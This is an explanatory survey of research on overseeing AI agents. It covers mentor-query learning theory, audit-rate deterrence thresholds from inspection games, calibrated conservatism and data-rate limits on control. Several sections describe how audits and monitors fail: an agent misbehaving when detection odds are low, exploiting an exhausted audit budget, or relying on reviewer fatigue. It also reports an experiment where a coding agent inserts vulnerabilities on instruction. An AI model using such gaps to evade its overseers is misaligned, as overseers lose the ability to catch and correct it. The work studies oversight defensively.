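### Earning reward when actions can't be undone

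A robot that never moves may be perfectly safe, but designers also want robots that do useful work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). The agent can't tell which is which, so it can't safely try or ignore either action. Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent with a good policy only on the states the agent reaches. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell does as well as possible from then on, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead run the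 mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly the full length of the run.

The proof reuses the earlier result. If an agent avoids catastrophe almost as well as its mentor under every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, it must also reach nearly the same states as the mentor with nearly the same probabilities. If its total regret for catastrophe is at most R, its regret for reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) · R. So if R approaches zero as runs get longer, so does the average reward lost per step.

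The 2025 algorithm also asks less often. Both its regret and its number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Input dimensions n | Query rate over a million steps, 2024 | Query rate over a million steps, 2025 | Steps before the 2025 rate falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10^44 |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The exponent is so close to 1 because the agent must cover an n-dimensional space with queries, and they expect that starting from a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of queries. The algorithm also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one.

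### Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor

An agent that starts with a short list of possible environments can manage with far fewer questions. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies an agent with finitely many hypotheses about its environment and its advisor, and finitely many states. A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can get. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent acts on its own only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't discarded. Otherwise it lets the advisor act for that step.

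With a discount factor γ, the effective length of the run is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of that length. For a million steps, this is about 32, ignoring constant factors. Kosoy's agent can also outperform its advisor, approaching the best possible return even if the advisor rarely takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent reaches its mentor's level.

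The constants are large, however. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who takes the best action a tenth of the time, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the run is longer than about 28 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of hypotheses. Their agent collects models of the world, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models. It defers to the mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every option has a worst case of zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero, but they give no rate for either.

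The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is probably never the first to cause such an event. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model until the event occurs, so if β is high enough, the agent always takes the model into account and avoids the event. Designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. But if the model starts with a probability of one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the chance of failure below 1 percent.

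This also explains how a vanishing query rate can be safe here even though Plaut and colleagues prove that it is unsafe in general. The bound depends on the probability the agent initially assigns to the true environment. If the agent spreads its belief evenly over the 2^10,000 possibilities in the impossibility proof, that probability is about 10^(−3010). β would then have to differ from 1 by less than 10^(−3010), and the agent would presumably ask about almost everything.

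*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design with an explicit rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is now a large number the designers choose. After a long period of high rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected return, as a weighted average per step, falls to −1 or below. It also follows a mentor at random times to explore.

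The number of exploratory steps grows as T^(2/3) · log T, while the expected number of steps handed over for safety stays below a limit however long the agent runs. Both can be large. With the exploration schedule in the theorem, the mentor would control a little under a quarter of the first million steps at a discount factor of 0.9, and about three quarters at 0.99. The limit on safety handovers is L/(1 − γ) · log(1/w), where w is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true environment. If L is a million, γ is 0.9 and the environment takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 700 million steps.

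L has to be large because the agent is guaranteed to leave an event to the mentors only if L exceeds a constant times 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event. Adding twenty bits to K multiplies the required L by about a million. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it might never do something useful that no mentor could do. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the ideal agent isn't computable, but they hope neural networks can approximate it.

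### What the mentor has to be like

In all these results, the agent's safety depends on the mentor's. If a mentor runs a one-in-a-million risk at each step, its chance of getting through a million steps safely is 37 percent, and an agent with zero regret may do no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost perfectly safe, it may be better not to build the application.

A mentor who takes over partway through a run faces a harder task than one who acts from the beginning. An excellent driver might never let a car skid but still be unable to recover one that is already skidding. Kosoy's assumption covers this case by requiring the advisor to act safely in every state. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their mentors inherit situations created by other policies, and that researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe in those situations.

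The mentor's task is easier in another way, since the mentor only needs to know one safe action. Cohen and Hutter point out that an overseer who watches and intervenes might not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the overseer would never carry out. The theorems also assume that the mentor answers every query and doesn't get worse with repetition, which probably isn't true of a person who has to answer 100,000 questions.

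### Whether deployed agents ask

Agents built on language models usually decide whether to ask their users for help by judging the task, not by measuring how far the situation is from ones they have already asked about. That judgment is unreliable. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, such as cleaning up a downloads folder, in which an agent could act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Every model was less willing to go ahead when an action was changed from reversible to irreversible, by between 17 and 63 percentage points. Some paired scenarios also differed in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

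On 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally compared each model's judgment of a proposed action with its behavior when it had to do the task itself with simulated tools. All ten models stopped to ask less often when they had the tools, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. A designer who estimates an agent's query rate by asking what it would do may get a figure that is much too high. Three of the models followed explicit rules for similar decisions almost perfectly, so a written list of actions that always need permission may work better than the model's own judgment.

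*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents notice that they lack information. Agents completed 75 to 89 percent of tasks when given all the information they needed, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded necessary questions and discouraged needless ones made a 32-billion-parameter model better at asking and at finishing tasks, including in areas outside its training. The tasks involve missing information rather than danger, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety.

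Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from real use of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking more often on harder tasks is the right direction, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval before an action, while 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches.

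In a separate sample of tool use by agents built on the company's models, a model judged that about 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. An agent that could reliably recognize those actions would need to ask for help on only about 8 of every 1,000 actions. The theorems' algorithms have to ask far more often because they have no advance information about which actions are dangerous.

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve every action, so the query rate is 100 percent. The rate falls when users turn approval off, regardless of what the agent has learned. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They have partly replaced approving actions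 with watching the agent work, which helps only if they can intervene before an irreversible action.

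## How often an agent's conduct must be checked

An overseer who no longer approves an agent's actions in advance can still check some of them afterwards. The audit rate is the share of actions the overseer checks this way. Checking takes time, so designers want to know how low the rate can go before the agent benefits from misconduct.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose an agent gains b from misconduct that nobody catches and loses F from misconduct that an overseer catches, both compared with behaving well. If the probability of detection is p, the expected gain from misconduct is (1 − p) · b − p · F. Misconduct is unprofitable only if this is negative, which means

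p > b/(b + F).

With b = 1, the overseer must catch more than 10 percent of misconduct if F = 9, and more than 1 percent if F = 99. For an agent that maximizes its expected return, the condition is necessary and sufficient for deterrence. It isn't necessary for good conduct, because an agent with nothing to gain from misconduct doesn't need deterring.

The calculation goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offense if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. An offender who is caught keeps the gain but also incurs the penalty, so the lowest probability of being caught that deters the offense is the gain divided by the penalty. A gain of 1 and a penalty of 10 again give a threshold of 10 percent. Delaying the penalty raises this threshold, just as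 it raises the necessary penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a delay of ten steps raises it from 10 to 29 percent.

Becker also worked out the cheapest way to deter crime. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the product of the detection probability and the penalty. Catching people costs money, so the state should catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily. Judges tend to believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and Becker shows this would be true if offenders liked risk.

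An agent that maximizes expected reward is indifferent to risk in this sense, but Becker's recipe may still fail in training. At a detection rate of 1 percent, an agent that tries a form of misconduct 50 times has a 61 percent chance of never being caught. In that case, its training includes only the gains from misconduct, and the size of the penalty has no effect on what it learns.

### Why inspection leaves some misconduct

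The threshold assumes a fixed audit rate, but overseers who find nothing wrong tend to check less. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version in which a citizen gains g from a crime and incurs a penalty P if an inspector checks. The inspector loses k on each inspection and gains r, which is larger than k, for catching a crime.

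No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the citizen obeys the law. Inspecting is then a waste, so the inspector stops, and crime pays again. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random:

- The citizen commits a crime with probability k/r, which makes inspecting and not inspecting equally good for the inspector.
- The inspector inspects with probability g/P, which makes crime and obedience equally good for the citizen.

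With k = 1, r = 20, g = 1 and P = 10, the crime rate is 5 percent and the inspection rate is 10 percent. The inspection rate equals the deterrence threshold, and some crime remains because without it nobody would have a reason to inspect.

Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the inspection rate to 1 percent but leaves the crime rate at 5 percent, so slightly more crime goes undetected. To reduce crime in this equilibrium, designers have to make inspections cheaper or reward inspectors more for catching crime. If k falls to 0.2, the crime rate falls to 1 percent.

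Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that penalties do matter once the model has a limited number of people who copy their more successful peers. The crime and inspection rates then circle around the equilibrium until chance eliminates either crime or obedience. In their simulations, crime was more likely to die out when penalties were very high or barely above the gain from crime than when they were in between. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty made no difference. A company that audits its own AI agents has little in common with such a population, but the result shows that the paradox depends on how the players adjust to each other.

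A firmer solution is for the inspector to commit to an inspection rate and announce it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that under reasonable assumptions the other party then obeys the rules, even if inspections sometimes raise false alarms. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party behaves legally as long as some inspections remain. This scheme is therefore vulnerable to an agent that can tell when the audit budget has run out.

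Developers can commit to an audit rate more easily than a police force can, because they can write it into software. They still have to resist cutting it after months of clean results. The agent must also believe the rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that when inspection is hidden or the inspector hasn't committed to a rate, agents respond to the rate they expect. If the true rate is 15 percent and the threshold is 10 percent, an agent that expects 5 percent will still misbehave.

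### Training an auditor alongside the agent

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the inspection game into a method for training language models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to have the answer checked. The solver earns its ordinary reward unless a check finds the answer misaligned, which lowers its reward by G. It also gets an extra reward w for misaligned answers, which represents ordinary training's tendency to favor persuasive but wrong answers. Misalignment is unprofitable only if the audit rate exceeds w/G. This is the same threshold as before, with w in place of b and G in place of b + F.

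Within the model, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the training signal to favor alignment on a given question. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that the trained solver will be aligned. The auditor also has a threshold. If catching misalignment adds 10 to its reward, each check subtracts 1, and checking a correct answer brings no further penalty, the auditor stops checking once the solver is aligned more than 90 percent of the time. As in other inspection games, the only equilibrium is mixed, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily reach it.

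They also work out what happens when the check is unreliable. The threshold must then be divided by

(1 − 2e) · (t − f),

where e is the chance that the solver's answer turns out the opposite of what it aimed for, t is the share of misaligned answers that the judge condemns, and f is the share of aligned answers that the judge condemns by mistake. With e = 5 percent, t = 80 percent and f = 10 percent, a threshold of 10 percent becomes 16 percent. If t is 50 percent and f is 40 percent, it becomes 111 percent, so even checking every answer wouldn't deter the solver. False alarms matter because an agent that often gets punished for good work has less to lose by misbehaving.

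Agarwal and colleagues experimented with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter programming model. One, the solver, wrote code or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, wrote a test meant to expose a bug, or declined. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose the next set of rewards from eight options, based on how well the pair had done on held-out problems.

| Training | Wrong answers as a share of all held-out samples |
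|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards gave fewer wrong answers than the one trained with simple fixed rewards (57 percent against 84), but it also solved fewer problems. It tended to decline problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 99 percent of the problems it would have declined, compared with 85 percent of all problems. They ran each method only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

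The run with detailed fixed rewards tests the theory more directly. Partway through training, its auditor was declining to inspect 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved and the rewards no longer made inspection worthwhile. That is probably not the whole explanation, because about 60 percent of this solver's held-out samples were still wrong at the end, which would have left plenty to catch for an auditor that was good at finding bugs.

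In case the auditor stops flagging answers, they propose sending the judge a random share of the unflagged answers as well as every flagged one. Suppose the auditor flags 60 percent of misaligned answers and 10 percent of aligned ones, and the judge also reviews 5 percent of the rest. With the first judge above, this deters the solver as long as w/G is below 43 percent. If the auditor stops flagging altogether, the limit drops to about 3 percent. To keep the limit at 10 percent through random review alone, the judge would have to review 16 percent of answers.

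### A sufficient level of caution

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), overseers influence the agent's choice before it acts. The agent scores each option for usefulness, and several weaker overseers give each option their own scores. An option's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The agent picks the option whose usefulness score minus λ times its penalty is highest, where λ is the level of conservatism.

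Let B be the most that any option can exceed the fallback in usefulness, and let κ be the smallest penalty on any harmful option. A harmful option then beats the fallback by at most B − λκ, so the agent never chooses one if

λ ≥ B/κ.

Overseers who are better at distinguishing harmful options produce a larger κ, which allows a lower λ. With B = 1, the agent is safe at λ = 10 if κ is 0.1, and at λ = 2 if κ is 0.5.

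This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one harmful option has an advantage of 1 and a penalty of 2, and another has an advantage of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.2. Setting λ to 0.5 rules out both, but the formula gives 5 because it combines the largest advantage with the smallest penalty. A designer who sets λ below B/κ may therefore still have a safe agent, whereas a designer who falls short of the threshold in Agarwal and colleagues' model is rewarding misconduct.

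B and κ are hard to know in advance, so the method raises λ after harm and lowers it otherwise. Overman and Bayati prove that the rate of harm approaches a target the designers choose, even if an adversary picks the situations. If λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.3, and the agent always picks the fallback once λ reaches 3, then the rate over 300 decisions exceeds the target by at most 3.7 percentage points.

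The researchers tested the method on 300 real software issues. A coding agent wrote three patches for each issue, and the one it had worked on longest had a 50 percent chance of containing a vulnerability that the researchers had told it to insert. Ten smaller models reviewed each patch.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
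| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most useful | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The basic guarantee requires someone to observe the harm after every decision. Overman and Bayati could do this because they knew which patches contained a vulnerability. They show that the method tolerates limited delays and random errors in these observations, but a consistent error can shift the rate of harm permanently. They also say that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average.

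### Whether enough checking means good conduct

An audit rate above the threshold makes misconduct worse for the agent, on average, than behaving well, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave. If the detection rate is 10 percent, an agent that misbehaves anyway, perhaps because it misjudges the odds, succeeds 90 percent of the time. This may be acceptable for small, repeated offenses, since after 22 of them the overseer has a 90 percent chance of having caught at least one. With a single catastrophic act, the overseer has only one chance to catch it, and checking afterwards doesn't undo it. If the act puts the agent beyond the reach of any penalty, F is zero and no detection rate below 100 percent deters it.

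The gap between deterrence and prevention is large in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a treaty in which two countries pause the development of advanced AI. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time and 1.0 if the other does. That makes b = 0.7 and F = 1.5, so the threshold is about 32 percent. At that level of monitoring, neither country gains by cheating, but an attempt would still succeed about 68 percent of the time.

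Reducing a secret advance's chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. The countries wouldn't agree to that much, because it would cost more than they gain from the treaty. The most monitoring they would accept still leaves a 51 percent chance. The amount of monitoring needed also rises over time, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a cheater needs less time to catch up. In the example, the treaty stops being supportable after 18.9 months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the percentages aren't estimates for any real treaty.

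The threshold applies to the effective rate, which is the probability that the overseer catches a given act, rather than the nominal rate, which is the share of acts the overseer looks at. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls and catches 80 percent of the faults in them. The nominal rate is 40 percent and the effective rate is 32 percent. Over three yearly audits, the chance of catching a fault that persists rises to 69 percent.

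That last figure assumes that each audit is an independent chance to notice the fault. If the auditor would miss the same 20 percent of faults every time, the figure is 63 percent, and it never exceeds 80 percent however many audits follow.

When humans check an agent, the effective rate of checking can fall while the nominal rate stays the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. People who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and they tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Over time they lose track of what the system is doing and lose the skills they would need to correct it. Experienced programmers, for instance, often assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them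 to recognize fatigue and adding deliberate pauses to the software.

Checking more actions can therefore catch fewer violations. Suppose a reviewer who checks 20 percent of an agent's actions notices 80 percent of the violations among them, but notices only 20 percent when checking half of all actions. The share of all violations caught falls from 16 percent to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how quickly attention declines. Designers could measure it by planting known violations among the actions under review and counting how many reviewers find. But as Hochberg (2026) makes clear in *Fixed or just hidden?*, the detection rate for visible misconduct doesn't give the rate for misconduct that the monitor sees less well.

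## How much information a controller needs

An overseer who catches a problem also has to correct it before it does much damage. Control engineers face a similar task with unstable machines, where a small error grows by itself unless corrected. A broom balanced on a fingertip is unstable because the further it leans, the faster it falls. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information per step that a controller needs to keep such an error within limits. Some writers on AI governance use a related principle, Ashby's law of requisite variety, to argue that people can't oversee large numbers of AI agents without help.

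### An error that triples at every step

Suppose *x* is how far a machine is from its target, and each step multiplies *x* by *a* unless the controller corrects it. A sensor measures *x* exactly but can send the controller only *R* bits per step, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The controller can then add any correction to *x*.

At first the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval. Each step changes the width of this interval in two ways:

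- R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so at best they cut the interval to 1/2^R of its width.
- The machine's motion then stretches the interval by a. The controller's correction moves the interval but doesn't make it narrower.

Each step therefore multiplies the width by a/2^R. The width stays limited only if this factor is at most 1, which means

R ≥ log2(a),

where log2 is the logarithm to base 2. A cleverer code can't get around this. Over t steps the controller can receive at most 2^(Rt) different messages, so at least one of them leaves it with 1/2^(Rt) of the original interval or more, and the machine has meanwhile stretched that piece by a^t.

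For a = 3 the minimum is 1.585 bits per step. With one bit per step, the width grows by half each time and is 58 times its original size after 10 steps. With two bits per step, it shrinks by a quarter each time. The number of bits can vary from step to step, so the average doesn't have to be a whole number. Alternating between one and two bits, an average of 1.5, multiplies the width by 9/8 every two steps, so it fails. Sending two bits on three steps out of five and one bit on the other two, an average of 1.6, multiplies the width by 243/256 every five steps, so it works.

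Disturbances also affect real machines. Suppose they add 1 to the width at every step. With two bits per step, the width settles at 4. With the 1.6-bit pattern, it eventually varies between about 75 and 130, and at exactly 1.585 bits it grows forever, so the rate must be strictly above the minimum. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) gives a general version of this result. Noise changes the rate needed to keep the average squared error below a chosen level, but not the minimum rate for keeping that error finite.

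The minimum also assumes that the uncertainty fills a whole interval. As Sahai and Mitter point out in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, a machine with a = 4 needs one bit per step, not two, if it starts from a known position and every disturbance is exactly +1 or −1.

Most machines can go wrong in several ways at once. Engineers split the motion of a linear system into modes, each of which multiplies by its own factor, called an eigenvalue. The condition becomes

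R > log2|a₁| + log2|a₂| + …,

where the sum covers only the unstable modes. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit Nair and Evans with the result that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a digital link with a limited bit rate. A machine with factors of 3, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 2.585 bits per step. The third mode dies out without help, but it doesn't reduce what the other two need.

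### When the channel loses messages

The theorem assumes that every bit arrives. Engineers usually measure a noisy channel by its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry bits with as few errors as one likes, given enough delay. A capacity of at least log2(a) is still necessary, apart from special cases like the one above, but Sahai and Mitter show that a capacity above log2(a) isn't always sufficient.

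In their example, the error multiplies by 1.5 at every step, so the minimum is only 0.585 bits per step. The sensor sends the exact value of x, which has infinitely many digits, and the channel delivers the message half the time, so the channel's Shannon capacity is infinite. Whenever a message arrives, the controller cancels all of the error except the latest disturbance. But the chance of i losses in a row is 1/2^i, and meanwhile an old disturbance grows by a factor of 1.5^i.

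- For the average size of the error, each further loss multiplies the contribution by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The contributions shrink, and the average stays bounded.
- For the average squared error, each further loss multiplies the contribution by 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.125. The contributions grow, and the average has no limit.

For a = 3, the channel must lose fewer than a third of its messages to keep the average size bounded, and fewer than a ninth to keep the average squared size bounded. A channel with a loss rate between these limits meets only the first standard.

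Shannon capacity is too optimistic here because it allows any amount of delay, and the error grows while the controller waits. A stricter measure, zero-error capacity, requires perfect delivery within some fixed delay. It is too pessimistic because it is zero for this channel, where any run of losses is possible.

Sahai and Mitter's anytime capacity falls between these two. The receiver keeps revising its estimates of all past bits as new signals arrive. The channel has reliability α at a given rate if the chance that any bit sent d or more steps ago is still wrong is at most K · 2^(−αd), for some constant K. The anytime capacity C(α) is the highest rate at which the channel can achieve this. To keep the average of |x|^η bounded, the channel must satisfy

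C(η · log2(a)) ≥ log2(a).

The log2(a) on the right is the rate from the data-rate theorem. The reliability on the left is needed because a mistake made d steps ago has since grown by a factor of a^d, so the chance that it remains uncorrected must fall at least as fast as its effect grows. If a = 3 and the effect is measured by the average square, that chance must fall at least ninefold (3^2) with each extra step.

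To prove that the condition is necessary, Sahai and Mitter turn a control system into a messaging system. They connect any working controller to a simulated machine and encode a message in the disturbances. The controller can keep the machine steady only by cancelling the disturbances, so anyone who sees its corrections can work out the message. A channel good enough for control must therefore also be good enough for such messages. Anytime capacity above the threshold is also sufficient if the sensor's side can see the channel's output, so the condition is essentially exact for their problem.

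Watching a machine is easier than controlling it. Suppose a good controller already keeps the machine steady, and an observer tracks it over a channel that loses half its messages. The observer's average squared error stays bounded because its wrong estimates, unlike a controller's, don't affect what the machine does next.

Delay makes errors larger even when no message is lost. With a = 3, a disturbance of 1 grows to 243 if the correction comes five steps late. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* covers machines with several unstable modes. Each mode needs its own reliable stream of messages, and faster-growing modes need more reliable streams, so no single number determines whether a channel is good enough.

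### Information lost at the sensor

The data-rate theorem assumes that the sensor is perfect and that only the link to the controller limits information. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies sensors that lose information themselves, through noise or distortion. It measures how much each new reading reveals about the machine's state beyond what earlier readings revealed, averaged over time.

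The controller's readings must supply, on average, at least as many bits per step as the sum of logarithms in the data-rate theorem. At every step, the controller's uncertainty in bits rises by that sum and falls by the information in the new reading. If the readings supply less than the sum on average, the uncertainty grows without limit, and so does the error. Random disturbances only add to the uncertainty, so the condition is still necessary when they are present.

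Engineers can use this to reject a sensor before designing a controller. Suppose a sensor's readings stay between −2 and +2 before bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added. By Li and colleagues' formula, each reading carries at most ½ · log2(5), or about 1.16 bits. No controller can use this sensor to steady a machine that needs 1.585 bits per reading.

A controller can have the necessary amount of information and still fail, because the information can be of the wrong kind. For example, a sensor might report the distance from the target very precisely but not the side. The controller would then know that x is very close to either 10 or −10. Measured in bits, little uncertainty remains, but the best single estimate is 0, which is wrong by about 10. Li and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore adds to the threshold a measure of how far the remaining uncertainty departs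 from a bell curve. The condition also requires the uncertainty to be reasonably well behaved, and they prove it only for machines without random disturbances. In some common cases, including linear sensors with bell-curve noise, the added measure is zero, so the necessary and sufficient thresholds are the same.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a simpler limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things. The limit concerns a game played on a table. A disturbance determines the row, a regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome.

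Suppose that no column contains the same outcome twice. The regulator can then produce a given outcome at most once in each column, so with c columns it can produce that outcome for at most c rows. If there are r rows, at least r/c different outcomes must occur. With 9 rows and 3 columns, the regulator can't get below 3 outcomes. Ashby calls the number of possibilities "variety" and usually measures it by its logarithm, which gives

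variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

To hold the outcome constant, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. A photographer with 20 subjects that each need a different exposure or distance must have a camera with at least 20 settings.

The law is weaker when one response works for several disturbances. If a response can produce the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the lower bound on outcome variety falls by log k. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 100 outcomes must occur if k is 1, but a single outcome may be possible if k is 100. The regulator also needs less variety if several outcomes are acceptable.

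Having enough variety doesn't guarantee success. One of Ashby's tables has five disturbances and four responses. A controller needs only two of the responses to force outcome a every time, but even with all four it can't always force outcome b, because for some disturbances no response produces b.

People often quote the law without its condition, as a rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* says that this stronger version "does not hold in general". Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet copes with a complex environment of food and poisons. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless presents the stronger version as a theorem and derives a design rule for AI agents from it. *The Status of Requisite Variety*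 (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss options. Ashby would probably have agreed that the law is not empirical, since he wrote that it is about possible arrangements in a table and owes nothing to experiment.

### Whether unaided human oversight must fail

Ashby also applied the law to one person in charge of many others. He inferred that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to one man-power, and added that the future would have to test this. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, make a similar inference about people who supervise AI agents in companies. The variety of the agents' behavior grows rapidly with the number of agents and tools, while a person's capacity stays fixed. They conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". (They also cite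 the good regulator theorem, on which an overseer must have a model of the agents.)

Their first formula doesn't support this conclusion. It requires

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the entropy, or average uncertainty in bits, of the agents' behavior, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the behavior that remains once the overseer's response is known. The right side is the information that the responses carry about the behavior, and it can never exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore passes, including one who approves or rejects actions by tossing a coin without looking at them. Ashby's formula subtracts the variety that may remain in the outcomes, which is what gives it content.

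Their second formula is

V_human · G ≥ V_agents,

where V stands for variety and G is the gain from tools such as automatic sorting and summaries. This one can fail, but whether it does depends on which behavior needs regulating. Suppose an agent can take 1,000 different actions, and an overseer can only allow or stop each one. The strong version of Ashby's law calls for 1,000 responses. But if stopping an action always leaves things as they were, the "stop" column contains the same outcome 1,000 times, and the lower bound disappears. Two responses may be enough, provided that the overseer can tell which actions to stop. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains when this breaks down: emergency stops and rollbacks may not work on agents that take irreversible actions.

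Overseers can still run out of time. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge one, each person can judge 960 in an eight-hour day, so checking everything would take more than 1,000 people. If software reliably picks out the 8,000 actions that matter, nine people are enough, and G is 125. Telukunta and colleagues are right that oversight of large fleets needs tools or a great many people, but the obstacle in this example is workload, which is a managerial problem.

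How much information a controller needs also depends on how much error is acceptable. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that partial safety is worthless when the potential harm is existential, so no error is tolerable and the overseer's task is as hard as possible. Companies usually tolerate some mistakes, and Telukunta and colleagues themselves recommend an error budget for fleets of agents. A 99.9 percent success target allows 1,000 failures in a million decisions.

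They also collected 62 documented failures of AI agents and assigned each to the first type of safeguard that could have stopped it. For 52 this was a control on a single agent, and for 2 it was human oversight. They judged that 36 of the 52 also involved a weakness in oversight. This is some evidence that safeguards tend to fail together. The collection doesn't test the formula, because it doesn't measure the variety of the agents' behavior or of the overseers' responses.

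Other papers apply these results more carefully. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law to argue that occasional audits can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) uses the data-rate theorem only as motivation and notes that a system can stay predictable while following the wrong path.

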